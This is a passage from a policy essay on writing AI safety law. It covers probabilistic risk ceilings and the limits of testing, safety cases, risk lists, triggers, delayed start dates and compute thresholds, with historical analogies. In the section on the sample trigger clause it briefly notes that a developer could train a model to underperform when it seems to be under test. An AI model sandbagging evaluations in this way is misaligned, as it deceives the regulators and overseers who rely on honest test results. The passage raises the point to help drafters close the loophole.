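In its 2023 *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)*, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for quantitative bounds on AI risk, modeled on safety standards for aircraft, nuclear power and medicine. Developers would have to prove to government-appointed experts that they meet the requirements.

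A probability ceiling lasts because it doesn't mention any specific technology. It also stops a company from deciding what risk is acceptable after it has built a model and wants to sell it. Koessler and colleagues add that a common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a regulator treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently.

Suppose a legislature sets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly probability of a catastrophe from all frontier models combined. Over 50 years, this would allow about a 0.5% chance of at least one catastrophe. If five developers each have four models in use, and the regulator tracks five kinds of risk for each model, dividing the ceiling equally into 100 shares (5 × 4 × 5) gives each model a yearly limit of one in a million for each kind of risk.

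Dividing the total risk limit into shares is safe even if the risks are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. But the right size for each share depends on the number of models. If the statute fixed the limit at one in a million per share and the market grew from 20 models to 2,000, the total permitted risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The legislature should therefore fix the total and let the regulator divide it.

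The regulator could also let a developer trade one risk against another. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues report that the industry later moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same and made licensing simpler.

A ceiling also needs a baseline, since criminals attacked computer networks long before AI existed. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the risk that AI adds, and to measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But developers don't agree on which baseline to use, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). If each developer may include its competitors' models in the baseline, they can all claim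 to add almost no risk while the total keeps rising. The statute can prevent this by measuring the increase against a world without frontier models.

Other industries give little guidance on what level of risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. A legislature could therefore cite a precedent for almost any figure in that range.

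### What testing can show

The main objection to a ceiling is that nobody can measure such small probabilities directly. Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

According to *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), it takes 29 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 10%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million trials if one fails.

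For a yearly limit, the natural trial is one model in use for one year. The 20 models in the example would need 150,000 years to produce three million such trials. Counting individual requests instead doesn't help. If a model answers a billion requests a year, a yearly limit of one in a million allows a catastrophe in one request per quadrillion, and showing that would take three quadrillion tests.

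A developer can test something smaller, such as whether a model's safeguards block requests for help with a weapon. It could run three million of those tests automatically, but they would hardly be independent. Suppose they are variations on 1,000 methods of attack, and the model either resists a method every time or never does. The developer then has only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of one in a million. The formula also assumes trials are drawn at random from actual use, but real attackers look for the one method that works.

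Nuclear engineers have the same problem on a smaller scale. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that the assessment of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, used a target of one failure per 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 independent tests without a failure, which is feasible for a system with one narrow function. That paper and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculate how much confidence an assessor can still have when the tests are not independent.

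Aviation can't test its way to one in a billion either. That would take three billion flight-hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that software assurance supports such low rates indirectly, by giving engineers confidence that the program contains no serious faults at all. Let q be the probability that the program is free of them, and p its failure rate per flight if it isn't. The chance of n flights without a failure is:

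q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first term stays the same. If careful design and review justify 99% confidence that an aircraft's software has no faults, there is at least a 99% chance that it will never fail. The most critical aviation software must meet 71 assurance objectives to justify this kind of confidence.

The argument works because engineers can check a program against a written specification. A frontier model's behavior comes from training, and no specification lists everything the model should do. Koessler and colleagues note that understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail is still poor. A legislature that copied aviation's number would not get the methods that make it meaningful.

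### Safety cases and expert judgment

Developers can better estimate the risk of a catastrophe by dividing it into steps. They can present the estimates in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. For example, a developer might estimate that ten groups a year will seriously try to get a model's help with a weapon, that each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, and that a group with the model's help has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then at most 10 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one every 10,000 years.

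This is 100 times the one-in-a-million share. The developer would need another layer of protection that fails no more than once in 100 times, even when the first layer has failed. But the 1 in 1,000 figure for safeguards is now testable, since about 3,000 independent trials without a failure would support it. Experts have to estimate the number of groups and their chance of success.

The experts have little evidence to work with so far. Anterola and colleagues tried to make estimates of this kind for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They produced a working model for cyberattacks, but describe its parameter values as their own illustrative assumptions. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

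Combining confidence in separate claims is also difficult. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses a claim that a developer will detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This requires the developer to detect the attack within one day, update its safety case within five more, and shut the system down within another one. If an assessor is 90% sure of each of these three steps and treats them as independent, confidence in the overall claim is only 73%. Twenty independent claims at 95% each would give 36%. A more thorough safety case can therefore look less convincing than one that leaves things out, so a statute shouldn't make approval depend on a single confidence score.

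*Assurance 2.0* (2020) points out that "passed N tests" could describe a system that also failed some. To support the statistics, the claim must be that the system passed N tests in a row and had no other failures. A developer should therefore have to disclose every test run, including those from before it fixed a problem.

Any ceiling also gives developers a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking different people about different steps. One group would estimate the chance that an attacker could acquire a pathogen, and another the chance that the attacker could release it. No assessor would then know which answer would push the total over the limit.

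They conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They mainly recommend using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, which developers can test much more reliably. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements. In an AI statute, the ceiling should therefore bind the regulator that writes the rules. Developers would comply with the capability thresholds and safeguards that the regulator derives from it, and the regulator could revise these as estimates improve.

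### A fixed list of risks

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* relies on a list instead. Its blueprint for federal legislation would require every covered developer's safety framework to address five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, including large-scale influence operations
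- autonomy, including misalignment and loss of control

The statute would list the five risks, so the regulator could add to the list but never remove anything from it. The developer would have to explain how it tests for each risk, at what point it must respond, and when it would notify the federal government.

A list like ARI's prevents companies from quietly omitting a risk from their safety policies, as Anthropic did with cyber capabilities. Anterola and colleagues describe how one version of Anthropic's policy said that these capabilities could pose serious risks but postponed setting a threshold for them. The next major version, in February 2026, dropped the category. The company continued to test for cyber capabilities, but that policy did not commit it to adding safeguards if it found them.

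The list also lets the law expand without a new statute. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk contains a shorter list, which only the legislature can extend. If a model incited a riot that killed 60 people, the death toll would exceed SB 53's threshold. But SB 53's list doesn't include this kind of manipulation, which ARI's list would already cover.

A list of risks does little if developers only have to address each item. A developer could write two pages on each of the five risks, set every threshold absurdly high and still comply fully. ARI avoids this by having the regulator set minimum standards for the frameworks that it cannot later lower. The list can also grow too long, because an agency that can add risks but not remove them will seldom face criticism for adding another. If one of the five turns out to be harmless, developers will keep testing for it until Congress acts. That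 unnecessary testing is tolerable when the list has five broad subjects, but wouldn't be if it had fifty narrow ones.

### Matching the best available practice

If the law requires developers to match the best available practice, then when one developer finds a better safeguard, the others have to adopt it without any amendment. Duties of this general kind can last a long time. Koessler and colleagues trace the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule to a 1974 British workplace safety law, and industries around the world still use the rule, although critics call it vague.

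A duty to follow best practice is weak because the companies subject to it also decide what the best practice is. If none of them has a good defense against a risk, a poor defense satisfies the law. A company that develops a better safeguard raises its own costs and gives its competitors a reason to complain. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, note that firms under such rules have little incentive to innovate, because they generally earn nothing from exceeding the standard.

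In 1963, a rule based on what carmakers already did to reduce smog would have required no exhaust controls. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) describes how, in 1957, carmakers' own researchers had identified catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases, as the most promising approach. In March 1964 the companies told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. That June the state certified four devices as practical and affordable, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could meet the standards for the 1966 model year with their own engine adjustments and air pumps.

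ARI's blueprint treats proven practice as evidence of what is possible, but not as a limit on what the regulator may require. An AI law can likewise use best practice as a minimum for safeguards.

### The 1970 car standards

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set emissions limits that no existing technology could meet. It required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year. The limits fell from 34 to 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide and from 4.1 to 0.41 for hydrocarbons. By 1976, cars also had to emit no more than 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Cars had to meet these limits for their first 50,000 miles. Ford executive Lee Iacocca said the bill could stop car production and threatened the entire American economy, according to *Clean Air Act of 1970* by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site.

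The Act let the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if manufacturers couldn't meet them despite good-faith efforts. Five companies had applied by early 1972. At the hearings, the catalyst maker Engelhard said that its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles. Ford replied that Engelhard had tested it with special fuel and oil that wouldn't be on sale in 1975. In April 1973, after a court sent the applications back to him, the administrator gave the industry the extra year and set interim standards, as Time reported.

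Congress then postponed the standards itself, in 1974 and again in 1977. The second time, it also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. New cars first met the amended standards in 1981, according to *Milestones*, an EPA timeline. Congress had kept the original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, so cars met those about six years late. In 1990 Congress required a further 60% cut in nitrogen oxides by 1994, which lowered the limit from 1 gram to the 0.4 grams it had first required for 1976.

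Even so, the standards changed engineering well before cars met them in full. Carmakers fitted the first catalytic converters to most new cars in the 1975 model year. This achieved 83% of the final goal, according to the 1975 Congressional Record. Because lead ruins a catalyst, oil companies had to sell unleaded gasoline, which also sharply reduced lead in the air. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* describes how engineers began to redesign combustion itself instead of only capturing the exhaust.

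In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called the three-way converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides, "a theoretical possibility". In 1976 a Volvo equipped with one passed the original 1976 limits. Dexter attributes the core technology to suppliers outside the car industry, and thinks Congress might have weakened the standards further if foreign carmakers hadn't shown that the converter worked. He also credits fuel economy rules and competition, so the 1970 law wasn't solely responsible.

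Car safety rules from the same period did worse. The government ordered carmakers to provide automatic crash protection, in practice airbags, for front seats by July 1973, but the effort stalled and restarted for years. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that the outcome in such cases depends in large part on how the rules are implemented. In earlier work summarized by Lee and colleagues, Gerard and Lave pointed out that the safety agency could delay its own standards, while long delays in the emission standards needed an Act of Congress. Lee and colleagues think this explanation neglects how hard the two technologies were to develop.

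The car standards support fixing an ambitious number in a statute, but compliance with them was easier to measure than compliance with a ceiling on catastrophic risk would be. A laboratory can measure a car's emissions in grams per mile in an afternoon. The nearest equivalent in AI might be the share of expert attacks that get past a model's safeguards. A legislature could set a long-term target for that share, but the target's usefulness would depend on the quality of the test.

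### Checking a draft

Three faults suggest that a long-term standard will not work as intended.

A standard is faulty if no developer can fail it. This happens when the law only requires developers to "address" or "consider" a risk, or to follow a plan they may rewrite. Drafters can check for this fault by describing a developer that behaves badly but keeps its paperwork in order, and asking whether it would have broken the law.

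No one can verify that a model meets a risk ceiling of one in a million if developers only have to assert that it does. Vague wording causes the same problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

A safety standard that names a technique can become outdated. If Congress had required the catalytic converters available in 1970, it would have mandated a device that didn't reduce nitrogen oxides. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 proposal would require "non-removable kill-switches" in the most capable systems. A statute requiring that authorities be able to shut a system down would last longer than one requiring kill-switches.

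A standard that avoids these faults could combine all four forms:

> All developers' frontier models together shall add less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of catastrophic harm, compared with a world without frontier models. The regulator shall set capability thresholds and minimum safeguards to meet this limit, and shall publish its estimates and reasons. The thresholds and safeguards shall cover every risk listed in this section, and the regulator may add risks to the list. No safeguard is sufficient merely because it is common practice. If a model exceeds a threshold, its developer shall not deploy it without the required safeguards.

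A developer violates this standard if it deploys a model without the safeguards, and a court can determine this without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 could still be wrong by a factor of 100, and a regulator under pressure could reach it by choosing optimistic assumptions. Publication lets outside experts challenge those assumptions before a disaster shows they were wrong.

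## Delayed start dates and triggers

Developers would have good reason to weaken a standard like this one while it was still a bill, because it would cost them money as soon as it took effect. A legislature can reduce that pressure with a delayed start date, so that the provision begins to bind well after enactment. The theory is that people who can't tell how a rule will affect them have less reason to bend it in their own favor.

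### Rules that hide who will gain

*Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) examines legal rules that curb self-interest by leaving decision-makers unsure who will gain from their decisions. The name comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing what place they would have in society. Real legislators know their place, so a legal rule has to make it unclear how a decision will affect them. For example, an official who regulates the stock market can put her shares in a blind trust, so that she can't tell which of her decisions would raise their value.

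A long-lasting law may not have this effect if it starts immediately. Nobody knows what their interests will be in thirty years, but people who care mostly about the near future will choose whatever suits them next year. At the convention that drafted the US Constitution, George Mason urged the delegates to protect every class of people, because some of their own descendants would certainly end up poor. Vermeule doubts that such arguments change many votes, and many of the delegates bargained for the immediate interests of their own states.

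When a rule has a delayed start date, lawmakers can decide on it without weighing how it would affect them in the near future. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change to the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until voters have elected a new House of Representatives. A member who votes for a raise might lose that election, and the raise would then go to a rival.

The Constitution imposes the delay on every pay law, but the sponsors of an AI bill would choose the delay themselves, and the companies the bill covers could bargain for a longer one.

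The legislature also has to decide before the delay begins. The Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and Congress passed its ban in 1807, when it was clear who would gain and lose. An AI statute that left the decision about audits to the legislature in 2032 would have the same weakness.

Vermeule mainly worries that these rules also make decision-makers less active, because self-interest is part of what motivates people to act. A legislator who won't benefit from a law until long after leaving office has little reason to spend months negotiating it.

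### Laws that start in the distant future

*Legislative sunrises* (Fagan and Levmore, 2017) discusses laws that apply only in the distant future or only after some expected event. One of its examples is an agreement to create new federal judgeships after the next presidential election, made while neither party knows which president will fill them.

Congress could also delay the emergency power that the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce. If the power began in January 2029, after the next presidential election, neither party would know whose Secretary would hold it, and both would have a reason to guard against its abuse. The government would, however, go without the power for about two years.

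Fagan and Levmore are more skeptical of laws that separate benefits from burdens. When a government borrows to spend, today's voters enjoy the spending and later voters pay for it. They are more sympathetic to climate laws that impose burdens now to benefit later generations. Those generations are weakly represented, so the law is less likely to be a way to push burdens onto someone else. A delayed AI safety duty is closer to government borrowing, because its sponsors get credit at once, later companies pay the costs, and the public has no protection in the meantime.

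*Far-Future Commitments as a Policy Consensus Strategy*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes passing reforms that current interests would otherwise block, such as a tax on land values, with a much longer delay of 100 years before they start. Landowners would hardly notice, because a tax that far away has almost no effect on the price of land today. In the comments, the author says 50 years would have been a better choice.

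Most of the commenters were unconvinced. One predicted that interest groups 95 years from now would get the law repealed before it took effect. Another pointed out that a government can't bind its successors by statute, though it can bind itself by contract, and the author suggested issuing special government bonds that would make repeal expensive. A third commenter thought that people who oppose a policy will oppose it whatever its start date.

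Others asked who in 1923 could have written a good law for 2023. The author answered that the strategy suits only policies whose merits don't depend on circumstances, and claimed that voting reform and land taxes qualify. Few provisions of an AI law would qualify, though a limit on the risk of mass casualties might.

One commenter compared the proposal with the UK's commitment to reach net zero by 2050, which gives polluting industries notice to stop expanding and time to develop other products. Delay also helps companies comply with a law, even if it doesn't stop them from fighting it.

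### How much a delay reduces opposition

Suppose a rule will cost a company c dollars a year indefinitely, starting in T years, and the company discounts future costs at a yearly rate r. The cost in today's money is:

(c/r) × (1 + r)^−T

A delay of T years therefore multiplies the rule's cost in today's money by (1 + r)^−T, where r is the annual discount rate. The table uses a 10% discount rate and a hypothetical rule that costs a company $50 million a year, or $500 million in today's money if it starts immediately. The last column shows how much a lobbying campaign with a 5% chance of permanently blocking the rule would be worth to the company.

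| Delay | Weight of the cost today | Cost in today's money | Value of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $500 million | $25 million |
| 2 years | 83% | $413 million | $20.7 million |
| 5 years | 62% | $310 million | $15.5 million |
| 10 years | 39% | $193 million | $9.6 million |
| 50 years | 0.9% | $4.3 million | $0.2 million |

If the lobbying campaign costs $5 million, it is worth running unless the rule's start is delayed by about 17 years or more. No company was training large language models 17 years before 2026, so a delay long enough to discourage the lobbyists would probably outlast the technology that the rule was meant for. If the delay is short enough for the rule to still be relevant to AI, most of the opposition remains.

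The company can also let the bill pass and campaign against the law a year before it takes effect, when the company weighs the cost at 91% of the full amount. So even a 50-year delay mostly postpones the fight.

Uncertainty adds less to the effect of a delay than the theory suggests. A company that thinks it has a 70% chance of still training frontier models in five years would give the cost of a safety duty a weight of 43% (0.7 × 0.62). But this doubt wouldn't make the company impartial, because it knows that the duty will be a cost if it affects the company at all. Today's leading developers also presumably expect to still be leading in five years, since they are raising money to build larger models.

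Delay works better for provisions that favor some companies over others. A start-up can't be sure whether its revenue in ten years will be above or below a $500 million threshold, so it has some reason to want a threshold that is fair to companies on both sides.

Discounting also affects a law's supporters. A legislator who discounts at 10% a year gives the benefits of a rule that starts in ten years a weight of 39% too. If both sides discount at the same rate, delay doesn't change the balance between them.

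### Two AI laws that started late

Colorado and the European Union both passed AI laws that were due to take effect about two years later. Both are examples of what can happen between enactment and the start date, though neither law was mainly about catastrophic risk.

Colorado's governor signed the state's AI Act in May 2024. The act required companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and to assess the systems' impact every year. The state moved the start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and the law faced a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Legislators had been trying to revise the law since the governor signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes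 several years of negotiation between supporters of regulation and people worried about its cost. Many in the technology industry said the law would drive companies out of the state.

Colorado legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May 2026 and passed it by 9 May, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. The governor signed it on 14 May, so the original Act never took effect. The new law keeps duties on transparency and record-keeping but drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Its start is also delayed, to 1 January 2027, and a lawsuit by xAI could push it back further, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

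The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to start two or three years later. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested a further delay. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun. A table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists the new dates. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

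The EU postponed its main requirements but, unlike Colorado, didn't weaken them. The adopted text, on the Council of the EU's website, cites delays in preparing the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. But the original deadline had not been enough to get those standards finished on time.

The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment did not change the duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose AI models. Most of the EU's transparency duties had not started yet, but they also kept their date of 2 August 2026. The missing standards are therefore probably a better explanation of which duties were delayed than whether a duty had already started.

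Colorado is the clearer case of opponents using the time that a delay gave them. They had more than 20 months before the original start date, and then another five. During that time, no company had built its business around complying with the law, and nobody could point to a person it had protected. But the opponents might have won anyway, or the bill might never have passed without the delay.

Illinois will be another test, because its audits of frontier developers begin on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after enactment, and companies will have all of 2027 to ask for more time. California's SB 53 gave them much less, taking effect about three months after the governor signed it.

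Both delays were about two years, so neither case tests what a 50-year delay would do. They are consistent with the calculation that a two-year delay leaves 83% of the cost, and so most of the reason to fight. A drafter should delay an AI duty only for as long as companies and regulators need to prepare.

### Triggers

CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission had first proposed starting the duties after it confirmed that suitable standards or guidance were available. Companies would then have had six months to comply for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible start dates. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reported that the Council, which represents the member states, replaced this arrangement with fixed dates in March 2026. The final law kept them. Even if the standards are ready on 1 January 2027, the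 duties for stand-alone systems will start in December, five months later than under the Commission's plan.

The Commission's plan was a trigger, a condition written into law that brings a provision into force when it is met. The legislature then doesn't have to predict how fast AI will develop, and legislators who disagree about that can vote for the same bill. Suppose a duty begins only if AI becomes able to do a certain dangerous task, which would happen in five years if at all. A legislator who thinks the chance is 10% gives the cost a weight of 6% (0.1 × 0.62, the weight of a certain cost five years away), which is lower than for a duty that is certain to start in 25 years. A developer that thinks the chance is 80% gives it a weight of 50%. A trigger therefore wins over people who doubt that AI will advance, but does much less to win over the companies building it.

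Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes that legislatures pass many such conditional rules now. Some would work like a decision tree. For example, a law would increase unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich if AI destroyed jobs, or improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies if AI created them. Others would use a sliding scale, such as tightening access to AI models for medical research as the models became more powerful. Skladany argues that problems are easier to control early, and that companies would know in advance how the law would respond to what they built.

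Developers already use a voluntary version of triggers, called if-then commitments. A company promises to put a particular safeguard in place if a model reaches a particular capability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would make sure that consumers couldn't easily get this help from it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made such commitments. Skladany thinks these commitments are not enough, because they don't cover every developer, carry no penalties, and leave each company to decide what is safe. A trigger written into law could fix all three problems.

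He also considers it an advantage that legislators could change these rules later. That makes the rules easier to pass, but it also means a trigger protects them from repeal no better than a date does.

The choice of trigger determines who has to certify it and who can interfere with it.

| Trigger | Who could certify it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes a capability test | A government testing body | Developers hide what the model can do, or dispute the test |
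| A serious incident occurs | The regulator that receives incident reports | The harm comes first, and companies have a reason not to report it |
| Standards or staff are ready | The regulator or a standards body | Opponents slow the work or cut the budget |
| Unemployment or another economic measure passes a set level | A national statistics office | The figure is hard to fake, but a recession could cause the same change |

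A trigger can fail when the regulated company controls it. Huber's *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* describes how the US Clean Air Act exempted existing coal-fired power plants from strict emissions limits until their owners modified them. Congress expected many of the plants to close soon anyway. Instead, the owners kept old plants running, some for decades longer than anyone had expected, and fought for decades over which repairs counted as a "modification".

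Giving an agency control over when stricter rules start can delay them. Under a federal hazardous waste law, existing sites could follow looser rules until the Environmental Protection Agency decided on their permits. Thousands of applications piled up, so the looser rules lasted for years.

Huber finds that fixed timetables leave less room for argument, although companies lobby for generous ones and don't always meet them. For example, owners of underground fuel tanks had until December 1998 to upgrade or close them, and faced fines of up to $11,000 a day for continuing to use substandard tanks. Government auditors later estimated that more than a quarter of tanks did not comply with the rules.

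Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, favors a readiness trigger, under which a law takes effect only after the regulator shows that it can enforce it. His example is California's privacy agency, which missed its deadlines for writing rules, so a court postponed the rules. Under his approach, companies' duties would have waited until the agency had hired a set number of staff. Such a trigger protects companies from confused enforcement, but it also lets opponents block the law by denying the regulator money. A latest start date, like those in the Commission's plan, would limit how long they could delay it.

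### A sample trigger clause

One of the risks on ARI's list is automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of building their successors. A legislature might want strict controls on this without imposing them before they are needed. It could write:

> The duties in section 9 on the use of frontier models for AI research take effect 90 days after the earliest of the following:
>
> (a) the Testing Office publishes a result showing that a frontier model completed, without human help, at least half of the projects in the reference set, each of which would take a skilled researcher one month;
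>
> (b) the Testing Office misses a deadline for publishing a result;
>
> (c) 1 January 2030.
>
> The Testing Office shall test each frontier model, and publish the result, within 30 days of the model's release. Once the duties take effect, they continue to apply regardless of later test results.

The clause's worst fault is that it requires a test only before "release". A developer could use a model for its own research for months before selling it, and section 9 is meant to control that use. The clause should require a test before a developer uses the model internally.

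Chance could also set off the trigger early. Suppose the reference set has 20 projects and a model can complete 40% of such projects on average. It has about a 24% chance of completing ten or more of the 20. If five developers each have a model like this, there is about a 75% chance that at least one model reaches ten. With 200 projects, each model's chance of completing half would fall below 1%. But 200 projects of this size represent almost 17 years of work for one researcher, so preparing them could take a lot of expert labor.

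A developer that wanted to avoid the duties could train its model to do badly on research projects when it appeared to be being tested. A model's score also depends on the software tools the tester gives it, and the developer's own engineers may have better ones. The clause could require developers to disclose their own best results, with penalties for false statements. A company that already follows the controls, or is too small for section 9 to cover, might instead want to trigger the duties, because they would burden its competitors.

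Lawyers would argue about "without human help" and "a skilled researcher", much as they argued about "modification". A developer could ask a court to suspend a test result during the dispute. Part (c) limits what the developer could gain, because the duties would begin 90 days after 1 January 2030 whatever the court decided.

Part (b) is a statutory default, a rule that applies automatically if the responsible body misses its deadline. It prevents the Testing Office from blocking the duties by doing nothing. But it also lets an official who favors the duties start them by publishing one result late, and an office with too few staff could start them by accident. A short grace period would prevent most accidental starts.

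Ninety days may be too little time for a developer to build new controls, but a longer period would leave a dangerous capability uncontrolled. The clause could use two levels. Developers would have to prepare the controls and show them to the regulator once a model completed a quarter of the projects, then put them into use within days once a model completed half.

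## How a compute threshold goes out of date

A developer can check before training whether its model will cross a compute threshold, whereas the sample trigger clause depends on testing the finished model. But as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models. Developers also learn to build capable models with less compute, so the threshold misses more of them.

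### Why lawmakers count compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several reasons for basing thresholds on compute. A developer who knows the total in advance has time to protect the model's weights from theft during training. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the total from its own records without seeing the developer's data or code. And with a given training method, a developer can't cut compute without getting a weaker model.

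Training also costs more as compute increases. At the 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million, so a threshold at either level leaves out most universities and start-ups.

Lawmakers care about risk, which compute measures only indirectly. More compute reliably lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data it hasn't seen. Lower loss usually improves performance on real tasks, but sometimes the improvement is sudden. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of early GPT-3 models, which scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. More capable models tend to pose greater risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

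Compute predicts risk only indirectly, through loss and then capability, and each step loses information. Suppose the correlation at each of the three steps is 0.8, and each quantity depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8³, or about 0.51, so compute explains only about a quarter of the variation in risk. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the correlation between capability and risk.

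The choice of 10^26 has little technical basis. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that neither the US executive order nor the EU AI Act justified its number over a larger or smaller one. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had reached 10^26 when the order adopted it in 2023.

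### Counting the operations for one model

The formula C ≈ 6ND comes from counting arithmetic steps. For each token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

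This is 4% below the American threshold, so the law's coverage of the model depends on what the developer includes.

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run only | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| The main run, plus fine-tuning that takes 1% as much | 9.7 × 10^25 | No |
| The main run, plus fine-tuning that takes 14% as much | 1.09 × 10^26 | Yes |
| All of the previous row, plus a "teacher" model that took 2 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

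Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They would leave fine-tuning out of the compute count, partly because other companies fine-tune the same model many times and would have to recount each version. They wrote in 2024, but developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts that compute, and the EU AI Act also counts compute that a developer uses to generate training data.

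The last row involves distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting the teacher's training compute, because otherwise a developer could use most of its compute to train the teacher and report only the final run. The paper says that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, yet its widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training R1. Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, allow developers to leave out the teacher's training compute.

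Casper and colleagues would also count the compute used on abandoned branches of a project. They would exempt work that only reduces risk, such as filtering child abuse images out of the training data, so that a developer near the threshold has no reason to skip it. Each developer would file an itemized report that an auditor could check.

Even for the main run, the total depends on the counting method. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the sample model contained 2 trillion parameters but used only 400 billion per token, entering the larger number in the formula would give 4.8 × 10^26, five times the correct figure. An auditor could instead multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. At its advertised speed, an Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting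 for data. If they averaged 40% of that speed, an auditor who used the advertised figure would get 2.4 × 10^26, 2.5 times the correct figure. A statute that sets a threshold without a counting method therefore leaves room for honest disagreement as well as evasion.

### More models cross the threshold

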